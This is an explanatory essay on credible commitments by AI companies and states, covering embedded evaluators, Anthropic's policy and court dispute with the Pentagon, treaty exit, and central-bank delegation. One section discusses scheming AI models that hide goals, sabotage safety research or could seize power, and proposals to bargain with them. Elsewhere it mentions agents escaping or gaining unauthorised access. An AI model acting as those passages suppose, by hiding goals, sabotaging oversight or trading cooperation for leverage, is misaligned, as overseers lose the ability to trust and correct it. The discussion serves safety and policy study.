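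OpenAI was also refusing to trade with someone who had broken earlier deals, as the suppliers do in the repeated game. But it extended Cursor's access past the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get its newer ones. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on how its models and their outputs could be used.

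Refusing to trade is a weak punishment because the one who refuses also loses business, so both sides gain by making peace. A factory that expects suppliers to return after three months has less reason to fear losing them. But OpenAI came back with stricter terms, so SpaceX may still have been worse off because of its reputation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". If the companies keep these pledges, others will be more likely to see a breach, which is the first condition of the repeated game. When δ is 0.9, raising the chance of discovery from 10 to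 40 per cent raises the factory's expected loss from 27 to 108, so the loss now exceeds the gain from a breach worth 50.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods and access. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.

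Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

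Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, fits the open letter less well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the consulting firm already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will also pay for the firm's evaluation work.

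OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

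The four assessors have less access than an OpenAI employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

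Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet the September pledge. He also quotes Apollo's publishing terms, which bar it from reporting what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may reveal the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research (2026), in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, calls its right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement. This right helps a counterparty, who can at least learn where the evaluators couldn't look.

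By early December, Anthropic had begun to do what it pledged, and OpenAI had begun something smaller. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking its programme to the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September, which is less specific about access.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The largest test so far of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers the eight commitments that leading companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani broke each commitment into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

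OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The method can't distinguish a company that leaves its weights unprotected from one that protects them but publishes nothing about it. Outsiders have the same problem. They can't reward a company for keeping a promise, or punish it for breaking one, if they can't tell which it has done.

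### Making the rules harder to change

A company can try to bind itself by making its own rules hard to change. The simplest way is to publish them, which makes any change visible but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic keeps a public list of all eight versions of its policy since 2023, with a note on what changed. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, the board approved them, and the company had to publish them before they took effect.

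A notice period would give people who rely on a company's rules time before those rules change. Suppose a factory promises that any change to its payment rules, or to the notice period itself, will take effect only three months after it is announced. A supplier who needs two months to make parts can then safely start work, provided the factory keeps its promise. For an AI company, the delay should apply only to loosening a safety rule, because a developer that discovers a danger needs to tighten its rules at once.

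Anthropic's policy is an example of how a notice period for rule changes might matter. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a three-month notice period would have kept the stricter standard in force when the safeguards began.

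Companies can also give other people a say in their decisions. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and designed it to eventually elect a majority of the directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval. But the company can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy, which grants these newer powers, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust itself without the trustees' consent.

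Formal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

| Way of binding the company | What it gives a counterparty | Who can still change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
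| Published policy | A text to compare with the company's conduct | The company's management and board |
| Notice period in a policy | Time to prepare for a change | The company, after waiting, or at once if it ignores its own rule |
| Notice period in a contract | Time to prepare, and a claim if the company doesn't wait | Both parties together |
| Trust with power over the board | An objection from people who don't profit from the change | At Anthropic, a large supermajority of shareholders |
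| Outside evaluators | A better chance of learning about a breach | The company, which chooses them, agrees their access and can decline to renew |

A notice clause in a contract is the only one of these devices that a counterparty can enforce by itself. Cursor had such a contract with OpenAI, but the public has none with Anthropic. The other devices still let the company, its owners or its directors change their minds, and mainly make doing so slower, more visible or more embarrassing.

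### When the counterparty is an AI

Some researchers want AI companies to be able to make credible promises to their own AI systems. A model might hide goals that its developer never intended. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering such a model something in return for help. The paper concentrates on models with less than about a 1 per cent chance of seizing lasting power. Such a model should expect a more capable successor to replace it, possibly one with quite different goals, so it may have little to lose by accepting.

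Under the proposal, the company would give money to a foundation to spend on whatever the model cares about, as long as the spending wasn't harmful. In return, the model would show how it is dangerous, stop sabotaging safety research and reveal the security weaknesses it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people had better tools to check from saved records whether the model had kept to the deal.

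The model has strong reasons to doubt such an offer, because almost none of the conditions for reputation hold. The company that develops it chooses its training data and routinely tests it in fictional situations. The model may be unable to tell a real offer from an experiment, or an employee from a customer pretending to be one. By default it forgets the negotiation, while the company remembers whatever the model gave away. The model can't take its work elsewhere, and the company can retrain it. Later models could refuse to deal with a company that had cheated earlier ones, but they learn about the past largely from data the company selects.

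A company can make up for some of this doubt by offering more. Suppose the model would lose 10 units of whatever it values by revealing its goals. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the company will keep its promise, it needs an offer worth more than 50 units. At 2 per cent it needs more than 500, but as Redwood Research notes, an implausibly high offer may seem less credible.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* tries to reduce the doubt directly. A company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that a model needs to be able to trust, and promise never to deceive a model intentionally between them. The draft then tries to make that promise believable:

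- Only designated administrators could use the markers, and software would remove them from anything that customers typed.
- The company would train its models to recognise the markers and would include records of their use in the training data, without filtering out violations.
- A compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter.
- The company would encourage employees to report violations and promise not to retaliate.
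- Even without the markers, it would not make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy.

The policy allows false statements between the markers in two cases. Training data may contain them, so that models can learn from real discussions of the policy, and the company may use them to test some models that it has trained to expect this. The draft is weaker on compensation. The company would state that it intends to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping it, especially if it deceived them, and would save their weights so that it could do so later. But it would make no firm commitment, because nobody has worked out the details.

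A model that doubts the company may also doubt the policy, since the company could have invented it. Publishing the policy early would help, because a long record of public argument is harder to fake. Forethought considers keeping the markers secret but publishing a mathematical fingerprint of them, so that a model could check they were genuine. However, the model would need outside software to check the fingerprint, and the company could fake the result.

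The legal backing is also weak. No law protects an AI from fraud, and an AI can't make a contract in its own name. Redwood Research therefore wants a foundation's trustees to represent the model's interests, so that the model has to trust the foundation more than the company. The law isn't designed for this, so the arrangement would depend heavily on choosing trustees who believe in the task. Forethought mentions that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties if it violated the honesty policy. If a foundation held that contract, someone outside the company would have a reason to look for violations. The draft policy doesn't specify how a company could amend it, but strongly recommends that any real version do so.

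Honesty toward models also makes safety research harder. Researchers learn how models behave by deceiving them, for example by making a model believe that a reckless company is training it. A model that always remembered the honesty policy would recognize the deception. Forethought's draft therefore lets the company create models that don't know about the policy, as long as it doesn't make them false offers of cooperation. To test how a model responds to a fake deal, researchers would generally have to use a model that knows the policy, and that model might guess that the deal wasn't real.

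Other objections concern the model's side of the deal. A model might agree without being able to keep its word in later conversations, or it might have been harmless all along. Redwood Research suggests paying only models that were scheming and could help. A reader of its proposal worried that a model could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises a more basic problem: a deal requires somebody who wants something, so it's hard to discuss deals with AI without treating it like a person.

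A company might have no deals to make with a fully correctable AI. Forethought points out that such a model would presumably have no desires of its own, so the company would have nothing to offer it. Deals are for cases where correctability has at least partly failed, and they shouldn't make later correction harder. A promise to save a model's weights could make it harder if the company felt bound to keep them in an emergency. Forethought suggests storing the weights so that the company can delete them quickly if an AI takeover seems imminent, which amounts to a safety exception to the promise.

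*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, so that the model doesn't have to rely on long-term promises. For example, a company might give a model computing time to use as it chooses on the day the model reports a security flaw. Such deals would also give later models a record to judge by. But honouring small, immediate deals is weak evidence that a company would pay a large sum years later, when the model that earned it is no longer in use.

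## Can states make binding promises about AI?

Most of what holds an AI company to its promises depends on a state. Courts award damages, officials seize the assets of a company that won't pay, and regulators can penalize a company for breaking a promise. When a state makes the promise itself, the courts and officials that would enforce it are its own, and it can change the law under which it promised. States are also principals of AI agents, because they operate AI systems and can order developers to change the systems they build.

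### Why a ruler can't sell his power

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will make any deal that leaves them all better off, whoever holds the rights at the start. If this also held in politics, a ruler would drop any policy that cost his subjects more than it earned him, because they could pay him to. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that such bargains fail because people in power can't bind their own future actions. There is "no outside agency with the coercive capacity" to hold them to the deal.

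Suppose a ruler earns 20 a year from a monopoly on salt that costs his subjects 50. They offer him 30 a year to abolish it, which would leave him 10 better off and them 20 better off. If they pay first, he can keep both the money and the monopoly. If he abolishes the monopoly first, he can restore it as soon as they have paid. He could give up his throne in return for a pension, but then his former subjects would hold the power and could stop paying. So the monopoly survives, although everyone would gain from ending it.

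A laboratory experiment described in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports this reasoning. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if one player had more ways than another. But an experimenter can enforce players' commitments, while states have no one to enforce theirs.

The problem gets worse if one side expects to become much stronger, as many governments hope to do with AI. Suppose states A and B divide an income of 100 a year for the next eleven years. A war would cut the income to 80 a year and give all of it to the winner. A has an even chance of winning today, so it can expect 40 a year from a war, or 440 in total. From next year B will have AI weapons that reduce A's chance to 10 per cent, and A would then accept as little as 8 a year rather than fight. Even if B hands over the whole 100 this year, A can count on only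 100 + 10 × 8 = 180, so it does better by attacking now, although an even split would bring each side 550. B would promise the even split, but once it has the weapons it will have no reason to keep that promise. James Fearon, a political scientist, used this kind of reasoning in 1995 to explain why declining states sometimes start wars.

### Can a parliament tie its own hands?

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two things people can mean when they call a parliament all-powerful. A parliament with *continuing* power can make or repeal any law at any time but can never bind its successors. A parliament with *self-embracing* power can permanently limit itself. Hart compared these with two ideas of an all-powerful god, one who always keeps every power and one who can give some of it up. Both ideas are consistent, so logic alone doesn't determine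 which kind of parliament a country has. That depends on the rules its judges and officials accept, and Hart thought the British rules gave Parliament continuing power.

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 shows how one parliament can override a promise made by an earlier one. The act required a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons to call an early election. In 2019 the government repeatedly failed to get two-thirds, so Parliament passed a new act by simple majority, and the election took place that December.

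The New South Wales legislature did bind itself. It passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the upper house or to repeal the referendum requirement. A later government got bills through both houses to do both without a referendum. The courts stopped it, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal, agreed with them. The ruling relied on a British statute that stood above the state's own laws, an outside authority that a fully independent state lacks.

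Suppose a government installs an AI to detect fraud in its own spending and promises that no minister will alter it for ten years. In Britain, a later Parliament could remove that protection with an ordinary act. Requiring a referendum would make this harder, and a written constitution can make it harder still, provided that the people in power obey it. But the same protection would delay repairs if the AI were faulty. It would be safer to let officials switch the AI off at once and require a referendum only before they replace it.

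### How the United States paid for changing its mind

A state can also keep the power to change its laws and agree to compensate the people who lose by the change. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of hundreds of savings banks, known as thrifts, in the 1980s. The federal fund that insured their deposits didn't have enough money to close all the failing thrifts, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over.

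The regulators offered these buyers favourable accounting. If a failing thrift had assets worth 100 and debts of 130, the buyer took on a shortfall of 30. Regulators let the buyer record that 30 as an asset called goodwill, count it towards the capital that every thrift had to hold, and write it off over many years. In 1989 Congress limited how far goodwill could count towards that capital, which left many buyers with too little. Of the three that brought this case, regulators seized two, and the third, Glendale Federal, survived by raising private money.

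Seven of the nine judges held the government liable in *United States v. Winstar Corp*, although nobody disputed that Congress could change the law. According to Fed Circuit Blog's summary, Congress had barred the government from honouring its agreements, but the agreements had put the risk of a legal change on the government, so it owed damages.

The government had relied on several doctrines that protect a state from its own contracts, and these still limit what the case offers a counterparty:

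- A contract gives up a sovereign power only if it says so in unmistakable terms. Four judges thought this rule didn't apply, because paying damages would not stop Congress from legislating.
- An official can't give up such a power without express authority to do so.
- A government can't contract away certain essential powers at all.
- A government doesn't owe damages as a contractor for general laws that it makes as a sovereign. This defence failed in *Winstar*, where the new law was aimed largely at the government's own bargains.

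No line of reasoning had majority support, so the case gives less guidance than one might expect from the vote. Glendale also had to wait until 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law, for its award of about $381 million to become secure. Anyone can sue the United States for breach of contract only because Congress has consented to such suits, and the Supreme Court said in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that Congress may withdraw that consent.

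Other countries give counterparties less protection. During the First World War, British officials promised Swedish shipowners that their ship, the *Amphitrite*, could leave again if it brought approved cargo to Britain. They then refused to let it leave. In 1921 an English judge dismissed the owners' claim for damages because such a promise could not limit the government's freedom to act for the nation's needs.

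Suppose an American agency hires a company to run an AI that controls river locks, and Congress then bans every model of that type because one has caused a disaster elsewhere. The company would probably recover nothing unless its contract, like those in *Winstar*, put the risk of a new law on the government. If Congress cancelled only this contract to save money, the company would have a much better claim. The doctrine on general laws therefore works like a *safety exception*, because a broad safety ban costs the government less than breaking a single contract. It also gives a government that wants to get out of one contract a reason to disguise the cancellation as a broad ban.

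### Leaving a treaty legally

States usually make promises to each other through treaties, and they usually leave a treaty by giving notice. Laurence Helfer (2005), a law professor, studied the *exit clauses* that let a state leave lawfully without the other members' consent, often with notice as the only requirement. An escape clause, by contrast, suspends an obligation temporarily and keeps the state in the treaty. Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, when states concluded more than 5,000 such treaties. Exit is therefore uncommon but a regular part of how treaties work.

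International law slows a state's exit from a treaty and keeps some of its obligations in force afterward. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) lists the duties to act in good faith and to give reasonable notice. The law also presumes that a state may not withdraw from only part of a treaty, or from a treaty with no exit clause. A state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed while it was a member.

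Leaving a treaty can also cost money. When Britain left the European Union, it agreed to settle its existing obligations, at a cost the Treasury estimated at £35–39 billion. A state that leaves loses the treaty's benefits, and other states may stop trusting it on unrelated matters.

These consequences don't always deter a state that wants badly enough to leave. Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it resumed the withdrawal, claiming that it had to wait only one more day, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. In February 2019 the United States, accusing Russia of cheating, gave six months' notice that it would leave a treaty banning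 land-based intermediate-range missiles. It tested such a missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

The length of notice a state must give before leaving a treaty matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and two states would each need eight months to prepare for such a run. State A prepares secretly for six months and then gives three months' notice. State B starts preparing when it receives the notice. On the day the treaty ends, A can begin training, while B still needs five months. With eight months' notice, both could begin on the day the treaty ends.

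### What another state could check

A long notice period helps only if both sides obey the treaty until it ends. A state can often break a promise about an AI system without giving notice, because it still controls the system. The longer the state would need to undo what an inspector has seen, the more a rival can rely on the promise.

| What the state promises | What an inspector could check | How the state could still break the promise |
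| --- | --- | --- |
| No training above a set amount of computing | Large data centres, their power use and their stocks of chips | Train in a hidden or foreign data centre, or find a method that needs less computing |
| Only an agreed version of a model runs in a shared system | Whether the model file matches a recorded mathematical fingerprint | Run a different copy elsewhere, or change the instructions and tools around the model |
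| A human approves every major attack | Written procedures, exercises and any physical keys | Change a software setting, or give the human two seconds to object |
| Serious incidents are reported to the other side | Whether domestic law makes companies report them | Keep quiet about an incident that the other side has not noticed |

A large data centre takes many months to build and is hard to hide, so an inspection of one stays informative for a while. But operators can alter a model within minutes of an inspector's departure and change it back before the next visit. Monitoring equipment that stays on the machines would help, but a military would fear that the equipment could reveal its secrets.

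As with companies, promises of restraint are the easiest for states to keep while still being able to correct their AI. A state that has promised not to connect an AI to its nuclear weapons never breaks that promise by switching an AI off. If two states rely on a shared AI to monitor a ceasefire, either can shut the AI down and leave the other unable to monitor the ceasefire or tell whether the reason for the shutdown was a fault or an attack.

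The order in which the two sides act also matters. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. By 1996 it had sent the last Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, Ukraine had already kept its side of the agreement and could no longer withhold the warheads. A state that deleted a powerful model in return for a promise would take a similar risk, though it could limit this by acting in stages, with each side destroying or shutting down a little at a time.

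### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have promised each other much less than this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calls it AI. Both promises are easy to keep, and neither requires a government to change any AI system.

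In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

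The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two governments had agreed not to start any "major military operation" unless a person takes part in the decision. This covers far more than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's television account does not define a major operation or what counts as involvement, and he mentioned no inspections. A state could comply by having an officer approve every operation that a computer recommends.

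Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He also assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance rests on the two men's friendship, so it is of little use to anyone planning beyond their time in office.

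The understandings may still be useful without a court to enforce them, because both sides have reasons to keep them. Each government has its own reasons to want a warning if an AI agent has escaped, and neither wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

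### The White House accord

At home, the US government has also relied on promises without legal force. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The government can still put pressure on such a company, for example by refusing to buy from it, but it doesn't have to, and the next administration can abandon the accord. If the government does nothing, members of the public have no claim against it either.

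### When a state overrides a company's promise

An honest, solvent developer can still have to break a promise because a state has changed the rules. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. A data centre that had promised computing power from these chips to a Chinese customer may be unable to deliver it lawfully. Unless the contract puts that risk on the data centre, the order may also excuse it from paying damages, leaving the customer to bear the loss.

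The longest public dispute over a developer's limits on its own AI has been between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department used Anthropic's model, Claude, under a usage policy written for the government. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

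The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. But the department would not accept the two limits. If it meant what it said, the limits would not have stopped it from doing anything it wanted to do at the time, but they would have taken away its freedom to change its mind. Anthropic's two prohibitions would have stayed the same even if the law changed. A promise to stay within the law leaves a state much of that freedom, because the state can change the law and its own lawyers interpret it first.

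The government then did much more than find another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 27 February and 3 March Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

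Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim", found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and set aside the designation before her. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to the administration, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

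The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of that argument. In April it had refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on what a company does, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement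 of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an ABC News report).

The military's complaint resembles the supplier's worry about the factory's off switch. The military was relying on a model that Anthropic could alter, and it feared that Anthropic would do so at a bad moment. A contract could have eased part of that fear by requiring notice before any change. But without a safety exception, Anthropic would have had to leave any dangerous fault in place during the notice period while soldiers used the system.

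Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its two limits, so the company kept its promise and lost business as a result. The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. A developer with less money, or with the Pentagon as its main customer, might have given in. The government also has stronger tools than refusing to buy. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to give priority to government orders, though it is unclear whether he could use it to make a developer retrain a model.

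Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

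## Does this only move the commitment problem up to the principal?

A factory, an AI developer or a government can promise what its AI will do, but each may later want to break that promise. The *relocation objection* is that handing a commitment to another party only changes who is tempted to break it. If a supplier doubts a purchasing agent because the managers can override it, the supplier has just as much reason to doubt the managers. The separation argument depends on the managers having some way to bind themselves, so its defenders need to explain how they could.

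Economists have argued about this problem in the case of central banks since the 1990s. Governments promise low inflation but have reasons to break the promise, so they hand monetary policy to an independent central bank to make people believe them. Critics reply that a government that can't keep a promise about inflation can't keep a promise to leave its central bank alone either.

### Why governments break promises of low inflation

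In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott described a problem that economists now call *time inconsistency*. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best one to follow once people have acted on the announcement. Suppose a government says it will never pay for flood relief, to keep people from building on a flood plain. If people build there anyway and the river floods, the government will want to help them. People who foresee this will build there. This can happen even when the government is sensible and wants only what its citizens want at each moment.

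One remedy is a rule that the government can't change later. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that such a rule can simply ban flood relief, or it can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as the government fixes them in advance.

Inflation works in a similar way. Workers and firms agree on next year's wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises for a while. A government that has persuaded everyone to expect stable prices can therefore gain from surprise inflation.

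Suppose the government wants output to be 2 per cent above its normal level, and each percentage point of surprise inflation raises output by 1 per cent. The government's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall from its output target. With no inflation and no surprise, the loss is 0² + 2² = 4.

| What people expect | What the government does | Inflation | Government's loss |
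| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inflation | Keeps its promise | 0% | 4 |
| No inflation | Breaks its promise | 1% | 2 |
| A broken promise | What people expect | 2% | 8 |

People who understand the government's position expect inflation of 2 per cent rather than zero, because that is the only rate at which the government has nothing to gain from another surprise. The country then has inflation with no increase in output above its normal level. The government would be better off if it could give up the power to surprise anyone.

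### Handing the decision to a central bank

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker creates less inflation on average, but does too little to steady output when something unexpected hits the economy. In the 1990s Carl Walsh, as well as Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, instead proposed a contract under which the banker would share the government's aims but pay a fine for inflation. In the example, a fine of 4 for each percentage point is exactly enough to remove the incentive to create inflation. A banker who creates 1 per cent inflation when people expect none then has a loss of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, compared with 4 for keeping prices stable.

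McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that such contracts do not overcome the government's motive to break its promise but "merely relocate it". The government has to enforce the fine, and once wages are set it would rather not. If it cancels the fine, the banker creates 1 per cent inflation and the government's loss falls from 4 to 2, the same gain it would have made by breaking a promise about inflation itself. Workers and firms can foresee a cancelled fine as easily as any other broken promise, so they expect 2 per cent again.

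McCallum treats the bank and the government as one consolidated body. Moving a decision from one of its offices to another changes nothing if that body can't commit itself. If it can, it could have committed to low inflation directly.

The objection doesn't make central bank independence pointless, and McCallum supports independence for another reason. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he explains that looser monetary policy begins to raise output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after a year or two. Because the benefits come first, impatient policymakers choose too much inflation. An independent bank with a long-term task and some insulation from daily politics can be more patient than politicians and give later inflation its proper weight. He had also argued in 1995 that a central bank without any binding device need not give in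 to temptation, since nothing stops it from behaving well.

### What if replacing the banker is expensive?

A natural reply to McCallum is that governments can't easily rewrite a central bank's terms. They may have to pass a law or overcome opposition from the bank's supporters, and they may alarm financial markets. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, added such "reappointment costs" to the model and found that they have both a benefit and a harm.

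Suppose changing the fine adds to the government's loss, and a large change adds much more than a small one. If the added loss is moderate, the government in the example would announce a fine of 4.8 per point and then cut it to 3.2. Everyone foresees the cut, and inflation settles at 0.4 per cent. The government's total loss, including the added loss, is 4.8, which is much better than 8 but worse than the 4 it would have if it could bind itself completely. Only an infinite added loss would remove the inflation altogether.

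The harm appears when the government also has a reputation to protect. Suppose people distrust the government for one period after any breach, then forgive it. As before, δ is the discount factor.

| | Government sets policy itself | Government delegates, with a moderate reappointment cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from a breach | 2 | 0.67 |
| Cost of a period of distrust | 4 | 0.8 |
| Lowest δ at which it keeps its promise | 0.5 | 0.83 |

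Reappointment costs make a breach less tempting, but they also make distrust less harmful to the government, because a distrusted government with a central bank still does fairly well. In this model the second effect is stronger. A government with a δ of 0.7 could keep inflation at zero through its own reputation, but not after it had delegated to a central bank. A government with a δ of 0.3 can't keep inflation at zero either way and is better off with the bank.

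The same thing could happen to the factory. It earns 30 on each order while suppliers trust it, and δ has to be at least 0.625 to stop it from cheating for a gain of 50. Suppose that suppliers who have lost trust would still sell to it if it made a bank deposit, which costs it 5 per order. Cheating would then cost the factory 5 on each later order instead of 30, and δ would have to be at least 0.91 to stop it. Many factories that could have traded on trust alone would have to use the deposit and earn 25 per order.

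McCallum and Jensen had suggested that a government wouldn't enforce the ideal contract with its central bank. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, argued that it wouldn't offer that contract in the first place. A government that follows its own incentives when choosing the contract, and takes the public's expectations as given, prefers a fine of zero. With no fine, the bank does exactly what the government would have done itself. The government would need self-control to choose the ideal fine, but it turned to a central bank because it lacked self-control.

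This result depends on how the government treats expectations. If people could read the contract before agreeing on wages, and could count on it to stay in force, the government would want the fine because it would lower their expectations. But the two sides disagree about whether people can count on that.

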